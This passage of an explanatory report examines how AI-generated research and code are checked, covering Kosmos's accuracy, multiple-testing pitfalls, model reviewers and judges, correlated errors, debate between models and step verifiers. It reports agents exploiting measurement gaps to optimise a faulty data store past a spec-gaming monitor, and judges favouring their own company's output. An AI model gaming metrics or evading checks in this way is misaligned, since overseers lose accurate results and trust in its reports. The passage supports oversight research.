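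In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or citations behind them. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

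| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The sample is small, especially for interpretations, where the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The developers also chose the three reports. Still, the pattern is easy to believe, because an expert can recompute an average or look up a citation but has to weigh an interpretation against every other explanation of the same facts. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the experts found that it makes excessively strong claims. Most readers also want interpretations from a report.

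Mitchener and colleagues describe a typical finding as a chain of about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 are right would be 0.3%. Not every error invalidates the conclusion, but someone has to find out which ones do. An average report has three or four findings, each based on eight or nine agent runs. Repeating all of these analyses would take an expert 48 to 72 hours per report, at the paper's estimate of two hours each. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automatic method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

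Even 72 hours is little time if the run really does months of work. Collaborating scientists estimated that one run's findings would have taken them 6.1 months on average. The developers calculated 4.1 months, counting two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each paper. But few people would read 1,500 papers for one project, so this second figure is a better measure of how much the system did than of how much time it saved.

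Outside researchers also examined seven individual findings, three of which repeated results that people had already obtained. In one case, Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It identified the same altered process as the original scientists, and its estimates for the 15 main chemicals matched theirs almost exactly. It also tried to rule out the possibility that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch instead of recycling them, but that would take a different experiment, because the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

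In one of its new findings, Kosmos found that nerve cells that are among the first to fail in Alzheimer's disease produce less of a group of proteins called flippases in ageing mice, while nearby immune cells become more active in removing other cells. It proposed that losing flippases marks the nerve cells for removal. The researchers saw the same changes, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human tissue, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one data set. Showing that the loss of flippases causes the removal would still take an experiment that lowers or restores them.

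### Many analyses of one data set

An agent can run a hundred analyses of the same data in an afternoon, and some will look like real effects by chance. Suppose an agent tests 200 proteins in blood samples for a link to a disease, and none has one. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. By that standard, about 10 of the 200 proteins will appear to be linked. If the agent reports the three strongest, with a fluent explanation of how each might cause the disease, a reader who sees only the report cannot tell that chance produced them.

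One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests gives 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. This also makes real but weak effects harder to detect. The correction works only if the analyst knows how many tests were run, which can be hard to establish. For a single protein, an agent might try three ways of handling unusual readings, two ways of scaling the data and four age groups, which makes 24 analyses. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck would be 71%. They overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. People also try multiple analyses, but they tend to stop sooner than an agent.

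Another remedy is to test the findings on new data. If researchers test the 10 chance findings on a second group of patients, on average only 0.5 will look significant again. This fails if the agent can see the second data set and keep adjusting its analysis until a finding looks significant.

In a report on diabetes, Kosmos examined a genetic variant near five genes and used several databases to test whether any of 12 regulatory proteins controls those genes. Its one significant match, for a protein called ATF3 (p = 0.042), rested on two of the five genes. Another database entry for ATF3 gave p = 0.31. Unless the 0.042 already allows for the number of comparisons, one result just under the threshold is about what chance would produce. The developers then looked for independent support and found good evidence linking one of the genes, SSR1, to diabetes, but that evidence supports a role for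 SSR1 much better than a role for ATF3.

Kosmos links its statements to code, which helps here because a checker can count the analyses behind a claim. But Kosmos cannot fetch outside data to test its findings, so the researchers had to do that themselves for the diabetes and Alzheimer's results.

### Measurable targets and machine time

Machine learning research should suit agents well because its experiments are programs and their results are usually scores. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist to do this research. It forms hypotheses, runs experiments, then writes and reviews a paper about the results. Sakana introduced the system in 2024 and put the cost at less than $15 a paper, which does not cover the work of a person checking whether the paper is right.

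A score lets an agent keep searching without waiting for a person, as AlphaEvolve does. An open-ended question, such as what makes nerve cells fail, has no score, so the agent has to judge for itself which results matter, and Kosmos did worst at this. Even when a score exists, it covers only what somebody decided to measure, and getting it can take a long time.

*From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that design data systems, the programs that store and retrieve information for websites and companies. The agents propose a design, write the code, test it, measure its speed and try again. Measuring one design properly means running it with different numbers of simultaneous users, which took about four hours, so a search through 100 designs would take almost 17 days for measurement alone. A faster model would not shorten this, since the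 program has to run for a while before its speed settles. Measuring fewer conditions would be quicker but would give the agents less information for their next design.

The agents also exploited gaps in the measurements. Zheng and colleagues gave the system a $50 budget to build a fast data store for their hardware, with requirements written in ordinary English. The result was fast but lost updates. For example, if two customers each buy one item from a stock of ten at the same moment, such a store could record nine items left instead of eight. The requirements didn't clearly specify the rules for simultaneous operations, so the whole budget went into improving a system that did the wrong thing.

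A second design, for a different kind of hardware, was also fast and handled heavy use well. But the researchers found a data race in it by reading the code. In a data race, two operations use the same data at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Tests often miss these faults because they appear only under particular timing. The system included an agent assigned to look for untested cases and attempts to game the specification, but the fault still got through.

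Zheng and colleagues propose writing the requirements as formal logic, searching for violations automatically, and proving the fast designs correct. The four-hour measurements would then compare only speed. They also propose a model that reads each design first and rejects those it judges hopeless, though they acknowledge that it might discard a breakthrough. They have not yet tested the full approach, and in their early trials the agent that wrote the proofs used substantially more computing than the one that wrote the code.

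### Automated laboratories

Robots can shorten experiments. They can mix chemicals, heat samples and take measurements day and night, and use each result to guide the next attempt without waiting for a person. This works well for experiments with small, repeatable steps and a quick final measurement, but much less well for studying how mice age, because the mice still take two years to grow old.

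Robin and Co-Scientist do not yet have this link. Robin outlines an experiment, and a scientist turns the outline into exact instructions and carries them out. The papers on both systems list better connections to automated laboratories as a priority, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory was over how its results were analyzed. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and the software then compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one predicted for the target. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

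The critics' main objection was that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two metals mix at random over the same positions in the crystal. Similar metals often mix this way, and the result can give nearly the same X-ray pattern as the compounds theory had predicted, in which each metal occupies its own regular positions. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better. The robots made the powders at the reported speed, but specialists took months to establish what the powders were.

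### Who discovered Anthropic's enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and narrowed them to 3,500, then to the 20 most promising. One agent reported a series of short repeated sequences beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein.

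The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's estimate that such a search would take an expert weeks or months. Human scientists then ran laboratory experiments, which suggested that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, before peer review, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

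Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years but had not published their findings. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says they had found the repeated sequences and the associated protein more than a year earlier. They had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

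Whether the finding was new is a separate question from whether Claude reached it independently. If Mestre's account is right, his group found the system first, but no search of published papers could have revealed that. Independence is harder to check because the evidence would be in Anthropic's training data and records of users' conversations, which outsiders cannot inspect. Two groups can find the same system independently, since they search similar databases for similar patterns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

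Kosmos's developers had planned for this problem. They treated a match with unpublished work as evidence that the system can make discoveries, so they chose three findings that Kosmos had not accessed during its run, two of which were still unpublished when the models' training ended. Anthropic's agents searched an open database without such precautions, so a match with someone's unpublished work is much harder to interpret. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts it gave the agents, which would at least show how much direction they received.

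## Models that check other models' work

A model reviewer is a language model that judges or criticises an output, often one that another model wrote. Tests, proofs and experiments take work to set up, but a person can give a model reviewer almost any text and ask what is wrong with it. The reviewer can read a paper in minutes and costs far less than an expert, but its verdict can be wrong, like any other language model output.

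### What goes in and what comes out

Model reviewers take five main forms:

| Form | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | The task, the output and a list of marking criteria | A grade, or a pass or fail |
| Critic | The output, sometimes with related files or papers | A list of faults and where they are |
| Voting panel | The same output, given to several judges | One verdict, by majority or unanimity |
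| Step scorer | An agent's work so far and the action it proposes next | A score for that action |
| Debate | A question and two opposing answers, each with a model arguing for it | A judge's choice between the answers |

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as graders of proofs for the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. Each model received a problem and a candidate solution, with or without a reference solution and marking scheme, and graded the candidate solution from 0 to 7. The researchers had planted errors in correct solutions, and experts had graded the results. Two experts gave grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

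Changing the number of votes needed to pass a proof can make a panel of model judges stricter or more lenient. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a proof to judge, together with a correct proof and a rubric. When a proof needed all three votes, human graders judged 85.5% of the accepted proofs correct. When it needed only two, the panel passed 91.2% of the correct proofs, the highest share of any rule, but its passes were less reliable. On a sample of 200 proofs, the panel did about as well as leading models that cost 4 to 100 times as much.

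### Where the 21% figure comes from

*The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, states that current AI detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. The figure matches the best result in a May 2025 test, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, in which Son, Hong and colleagues asked ten models to list the errors in 83 published papers. The papers contained 91 errors that their authors had admitted. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the faults o3 reported matched a known error, so a reader would have to check about 16 to find one. The researchers counted every unmatched fault as a false alarm, although some may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

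The 21% averages very different kinds of error. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reran this test with a newer model on only the 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these in one attempt, and Google's tool, which runs the same model many times, found 89.7%. They compare these results with the original 21.1%, but part of the improvement comes from choosing errors that suit models and from using a grader that accepted differently worded descriptions of the same error. They acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable because the grader was different.

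Running a model many times would find more errors but also produce more false alarms. In the paper's example, a model reports ten possible faults per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one, so ten runs produce about 100 possible faults, of which on average one is critical. The tool instead divides a paper into parts, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, then merges the reports and uses web search to remove invented references.

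Google offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, and it reviewed over 4,700 submissions. Of 733 authors who answered a survey at ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% said it had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. But only 65% found its comments mostly or entirely factual. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 12% reported such an error and 56% found the comments mostly or entirely factual. Most authors did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

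### What reviewers find and miss

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed decimal place to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The researchers ran twelve reviewers on the papers, including SKEPTHICAL, which they built themselves. This table gives the percentage of planted errors that some of them found in the astrophysics papers:

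| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

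Replacing a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt containing detailed checking instructions raised Gemini's total from 11.9% to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. A single detection rate for "AI" is therefore not very informative unless the model, the prompt and the kind of error are also specified.

SKEPTHICAL runs calculations in code and always reads the cited papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, could also download them but never did. Reading the sources helped much less on the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have already learned the literature. On those papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81.1% of all errors and SKEPTHICAL found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

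To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the reviewers on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported faults were clearly false. Mathematical complaints were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module classified these complaints, so its mistakes could affect the percentages.

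Planted errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but they may not resemble the mistakes that authors make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A deletion leaves no faulty sentence, so a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

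*LemmaBench* (2026) had models prove research-level mathematical lemmas (smaller results used in larger proofs) and had other models judge the proofs. Human experts agreed with 67–83% of the proofs that the judges accepted and found the rest wrong.

Models have quickly become better at reviewing code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected pull requests that had introduced bugs later confirmed by developers. They gave each pull request and its repository to a review agent and checked whether the bug appeared among the agent's five most serious comments. On 1,000 open-source cases, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. An agent running Opus 4.6, a model released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but 64.2% of those that people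 found only after it.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowing the rest of the project. The agents read and searched code but rarely ran it, and some were misled by comments in the code. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms.

Other tests suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that its own system found 12–20% of the known issues, and that 25–38% of its comments matched one. Claude Code with two other models found 23–29%, but only 7–8% of its comments matched. A developer would read three or four comments per known issue with OpenCodeReview's system and about 13 with Claude Code. Some unmatched comments may be valid, since human reviewers miss bugs too. The same limitation applies to *SWE-PRBench* (2026), where no model found more than 31% of the issues that human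 reviewers had raised.

### When writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer can have a low error rate and still catch few of a particular writer's mistakes. Suppose a writer and a reviewer would each get 10% of tasks wrong working alone, and the reviewer passes any answer it agrees with. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of tasks, so at most 1% of tasks end with a wrong answer that passes. If they always make the same mistakes on the same tasks, the review catches nothing and the figure is 10%.

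Most cases lie between these extremes. If each errs with probability q and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Share of tasks on which both err, when q = 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked judges which of two responses was better and compared the choices with trusted labels. For a panel of ten judges, all models that anyone can download, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. A panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5.

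Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge, whereas it would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. In theory, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

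Some of this correlation between judges' mistakes may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, three judges that all choose correctly appear to make the same mistake, and this effect is larger when real mistakes are rare. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own.

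Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

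Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade the others. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. A judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. This is a serious problem when a weaker model checks a stronger one, because the judge marks down the answers that the stronger model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

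Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models specialised for making decisions and found that both made largely the same errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by adding weaker judges to three leading models, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the leading models alone.

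Critics seem to overlap less than judges. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), two leading models and a pool of cheaper ones reviewed the same papers, and only about 32% of the errors caught by at least one of the three were caught by all three. This is probably because each critic closely examines different parts of a long paper, while judges choosing between two answers all face the same question. Pooling critics is therefore a good way to find more errors, but a person also has to read all their false alarms.

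### Debate before a judge

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models being judged. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide which copy argued better, which may be easier than working out the answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate between models helps people judge statements on little-known scientific topics. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. In an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised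 accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Accuracy improved, but 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which made the starting accuracy unusually low. Groups of human judges reached 65.3% with a vote that took their confidence into account.

Results were mixed when weaker models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of model judges did not improve significantly, even with more judges. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's verdict more often than a minority with the wrong one.

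Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several ways of supervising a stronger model. Debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

### Checking an agent's steps

An agent can waste a lot of computing after one bad decision, so checking its actions before it takes them might be worthwhile. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 software repairs with an agent running the model MiniMax-M2.7. At a checked step, the agent proposed several actions, a model scored them, and the agent carried out the best one.

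| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Only those that finish off a task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Those a trained verifier selected | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The three middle rows come from single runs in a preliminary study. Without checking, the share of tasks resolved varied by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run, so the gain from 75.5% to 76.6% could be chance. The difference in cost is much clearer, although the 1.29 excludes the cost of the model that identified the finishing steps and the 1.09 excludes the cost of running the small trained verifier.

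To build that verifier, the researchers carried out many possible actions and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6, score them after seeing the results. They then trained a small model to predict those scores without seeing the results. This model scores the agent's first proposed action, and the agent generates alternatives only if the score is low.

Checking every step is expensive mainly because the agent's growing history has to be reread each time. Suppose a run costs $1, with 80 cents for reading that history and 20 cents for writing. Under the researchers' cost formula, generating three candidates at each step raises the reading cost to $1.12 (repeated reading gets an 80% discount) and the writing cost to 60 cents. Scoring the candidates with the same large model adds another $1.20, for a total of $2.92. The run would have to be about 66% shorter to break even, but in the main tests checking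 shortened runs by at most 19%. Checking only 5% of steps raises the total to about $1.10.

The extra spending helped very little because the candidates came from the same model and often barely differed. When the researchers instead told the agent to propose deliberately different actions, it solved only about 70% of the tasks, probably because the instruction disrupted its normal way of working.

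The model that chose among the agent's attempts was also a weak judge. When the agent tried each task three times, at least one attempt succeeded for 82.2% of tasks. Letting the model choose among the three finished attempts resolved only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost of a single attempt. The model sometimes picked a failed repair when a correct one was available.

### Can checking be automated?

Jayaram and colleagues argue that human checking cannot keep pace with AI-assisted research, so AI has to do more of the checking. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models must already be fairly good at checking. Only three of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 had been withdrawn when he wrote, although many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. He adds that the model spent a large part of its effort checking its own work. Detection of known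 bugs in code review rose by about 24 percentage points in five months, which also supports the case for AI checking.

The opposing view is that a model's verdict is also an output that needs checking, and that it cannot establish validity unless it rests on something outside the model. Zubeldia and colleagues make a version of this argument. A reader can't tell how a model concluded that a sum is wrong, and another run may give a different verdict, whereas anyone can read and rerun a script that adds up the numbers. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore value a detection backed by a calculation more than one from a model alone, even when the detection rates are the same.

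Scientists rely on human referees, whose verdicts nobody can rerun either. Researchers can measure how often a reviewer is right on cases where they know the answer. That measurement is evidence from outside the model, so a verdict can be useful without a calculation behind it. It is harder to know whether an error rate measured on planted errors and old bugs still holds for new work by a stronger model, and Kim and colleagues' finding that judges penalise better models is a reason to doubt it.

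The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence so far. Mowshowitz wrote within days of the release, and experts can take months to check a difficult proof. Lean had also confirmed 300 of the remaining results, and the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. Only the other 400 or so results can be used to judge how well models check mathematics without a proof assistant.

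Experts could learn much more by fully checking a random sample of those 400. If they checked 100 and found no errors, the true error rate would very probably be below 3%, which would be good evidence that models can check proofs of this kind. If they found ten errors, readers would still need Lean or an expert. Researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models and record which wrong proofs the reviewers passed. If those proofs became rarer as quickly as the writers' mistakes did, the case for automation would be much stronger. If the remaining mistakes were increasingly ones that writer and reviewer shared, adding more model reviewers would not help.

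Empirical research needs a different test, because the evidence lies outside the paper. Researchers could ask models to predict which published findings will replicate, then repeat the experiments. Even very accurate predictions would rest on earlier experiments, and researchers would have to keep running new ones to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

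## Human code review in companies and open-source projects

People still do most of the code review at software companies. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), about 80% of the companies in a large Harvard study used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23% of the review comments and took part in 10.8% of the pull requests. The gains companies get from faster coding therefore depend on how much code their developers can review.

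### What a reviewer does

A pull request shows the reviewer a description of the change and a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Automatic tests have usually run already. The reviewer has to understand the change well enough to judge whether it solves the right problem, breaks anything nearby, and is written so that the next developer can follow it. They then approve it or send it back with comments, and a difficult change may go back several times.

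Much of what a reviewer needs to know is not in the diff. Suppose the agent fixed the online shop's double charges by keeping a list of recent payments in the server's memory. The code is tidy and the tests pass, but the shop runs on four servers, each with its own memory, and a customer who presses the button twice may reach two different ones. If requests go to servers at random, the customer still pays twice in three cases out of four. A reviewer who knows how the shop runs will spot this quickly, but others could miss it even after reading every line.

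Code from a model is often harder to review than a colleague's, partly because there is more of it. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found that large changes made with AI were 2.6 times the size of large changes made without it, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. There may also be nobody who can explain the code reliably. A colleague can say why they kept a list in memory, but the person who submits an agent's change may never have considered the question, and the agent's explanation may be as mistaken as its code. Clumsy names and half-finished comments often show where a human author was unsure, but a model's code rarely has them, so it looks polished even when it is wrong.

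Surveys suggest that many reviewers find AI-written code harder to understand or review than human-written code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, but only 26% were confident that they understand it as well as code written by people. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so benefits from such findings, reported in January 2026 that 38% of developers find AI-written code more work to review than a colleague's.

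### What happened at 655 companies

The best evidence on how this affects whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The records cover GitHub activity, calendar events and entries in Jira, a program teams use to manage tasks.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose company A adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while company B, which adopts them in the autumn, goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The method assumes that A would otherwise have grown as B did, so it attributes 30 of A's 40 extra pull requests to the agents. This would overstate the effect if A adopted agents because it was about to expand anyway. Over time, there are also fewer companies without agents to compare against, since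 95% had adopted them by March 2026.

Published figures from the paper differ because Chen and Stratton have revised it several times. The January 2026 version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, according to Jellyfish. The August version covered 718 firms. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a software developer's commentary on the paper.

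| Change after a company adopts agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time until a pull request is merged (earlier data) or approved (later data) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The 49% is a rise from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The article's summary also gives 49% as the increase in comments, but this seems to be a mistake, since the main text gives 35%.

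Companies therefore produced much more code but finished only slightly more work. In the later data, pull requests per completed task rose by about 19%. Some of the extra work went into corrections, because the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled in the earlier data. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that the size and complexity of tasks did not change, which suggests that bigger tasks were not hiding a real gain.

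Companies responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Review labour per pull request therefore rose by only about 6%, while the time to approval rose by more than half. Most of the added time was probably spent waiting for a reviewer to start and for the author and reviewer to answer each other, which fits the earlier queue calculation.

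Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews and new employees need time to learn it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this kind of scarcity, but Chen and Stratton's figures don't show whether reviewers are losing their skills.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams approve AI-written code without reading it properly, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now says review is working under heavy load, since reviewers send back the worse code before it reaches customers. He cautions, however, that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor guide to serious failures, which the paper has no data on.

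Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These figures come from a model of an average firm and depend on trends that may not last. The larger figure is a good argument for faster review only if reviewers would still catch the same mistakes.

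### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company's experience looks much more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Its 802 developers reached 2.09 times the starting level. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and later reverted (undid) about the same share.

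Over the same period, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were also more pull requests overall, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

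The steady revert rate is some evidence that this did no serious harm. The evidence is limited because people revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. A developer who finds a small bug usually writes a fix instead, and a change that works but is hard to understand may cause no trouble for a year. He and colleagues warn that review statistics are a poor measure of human oversight once automatic systems do most of the reviewing.

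AI-written changes also took about 22% longer from start to finish than other changes. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and traced the delay to the wait for a first human review.

### Why more code hasn't meant much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, the sets of changes that a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the developer types, by 140% once developers also had agents that work interactively, and by 180% once they also had agents that work alone. These figures are cumulative, so 180% is the total effect of all three.

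The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. IT Brew reports different figures from the same study, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. It attributes those increases to agents that work alongside the developer, so the figures probably describe only one of the three generations of tools.

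Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating AI and human work as inputs that firms can only partly substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%.

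The standard formula for output with this elasticity shows how severe the limit is. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work further down the line, each equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

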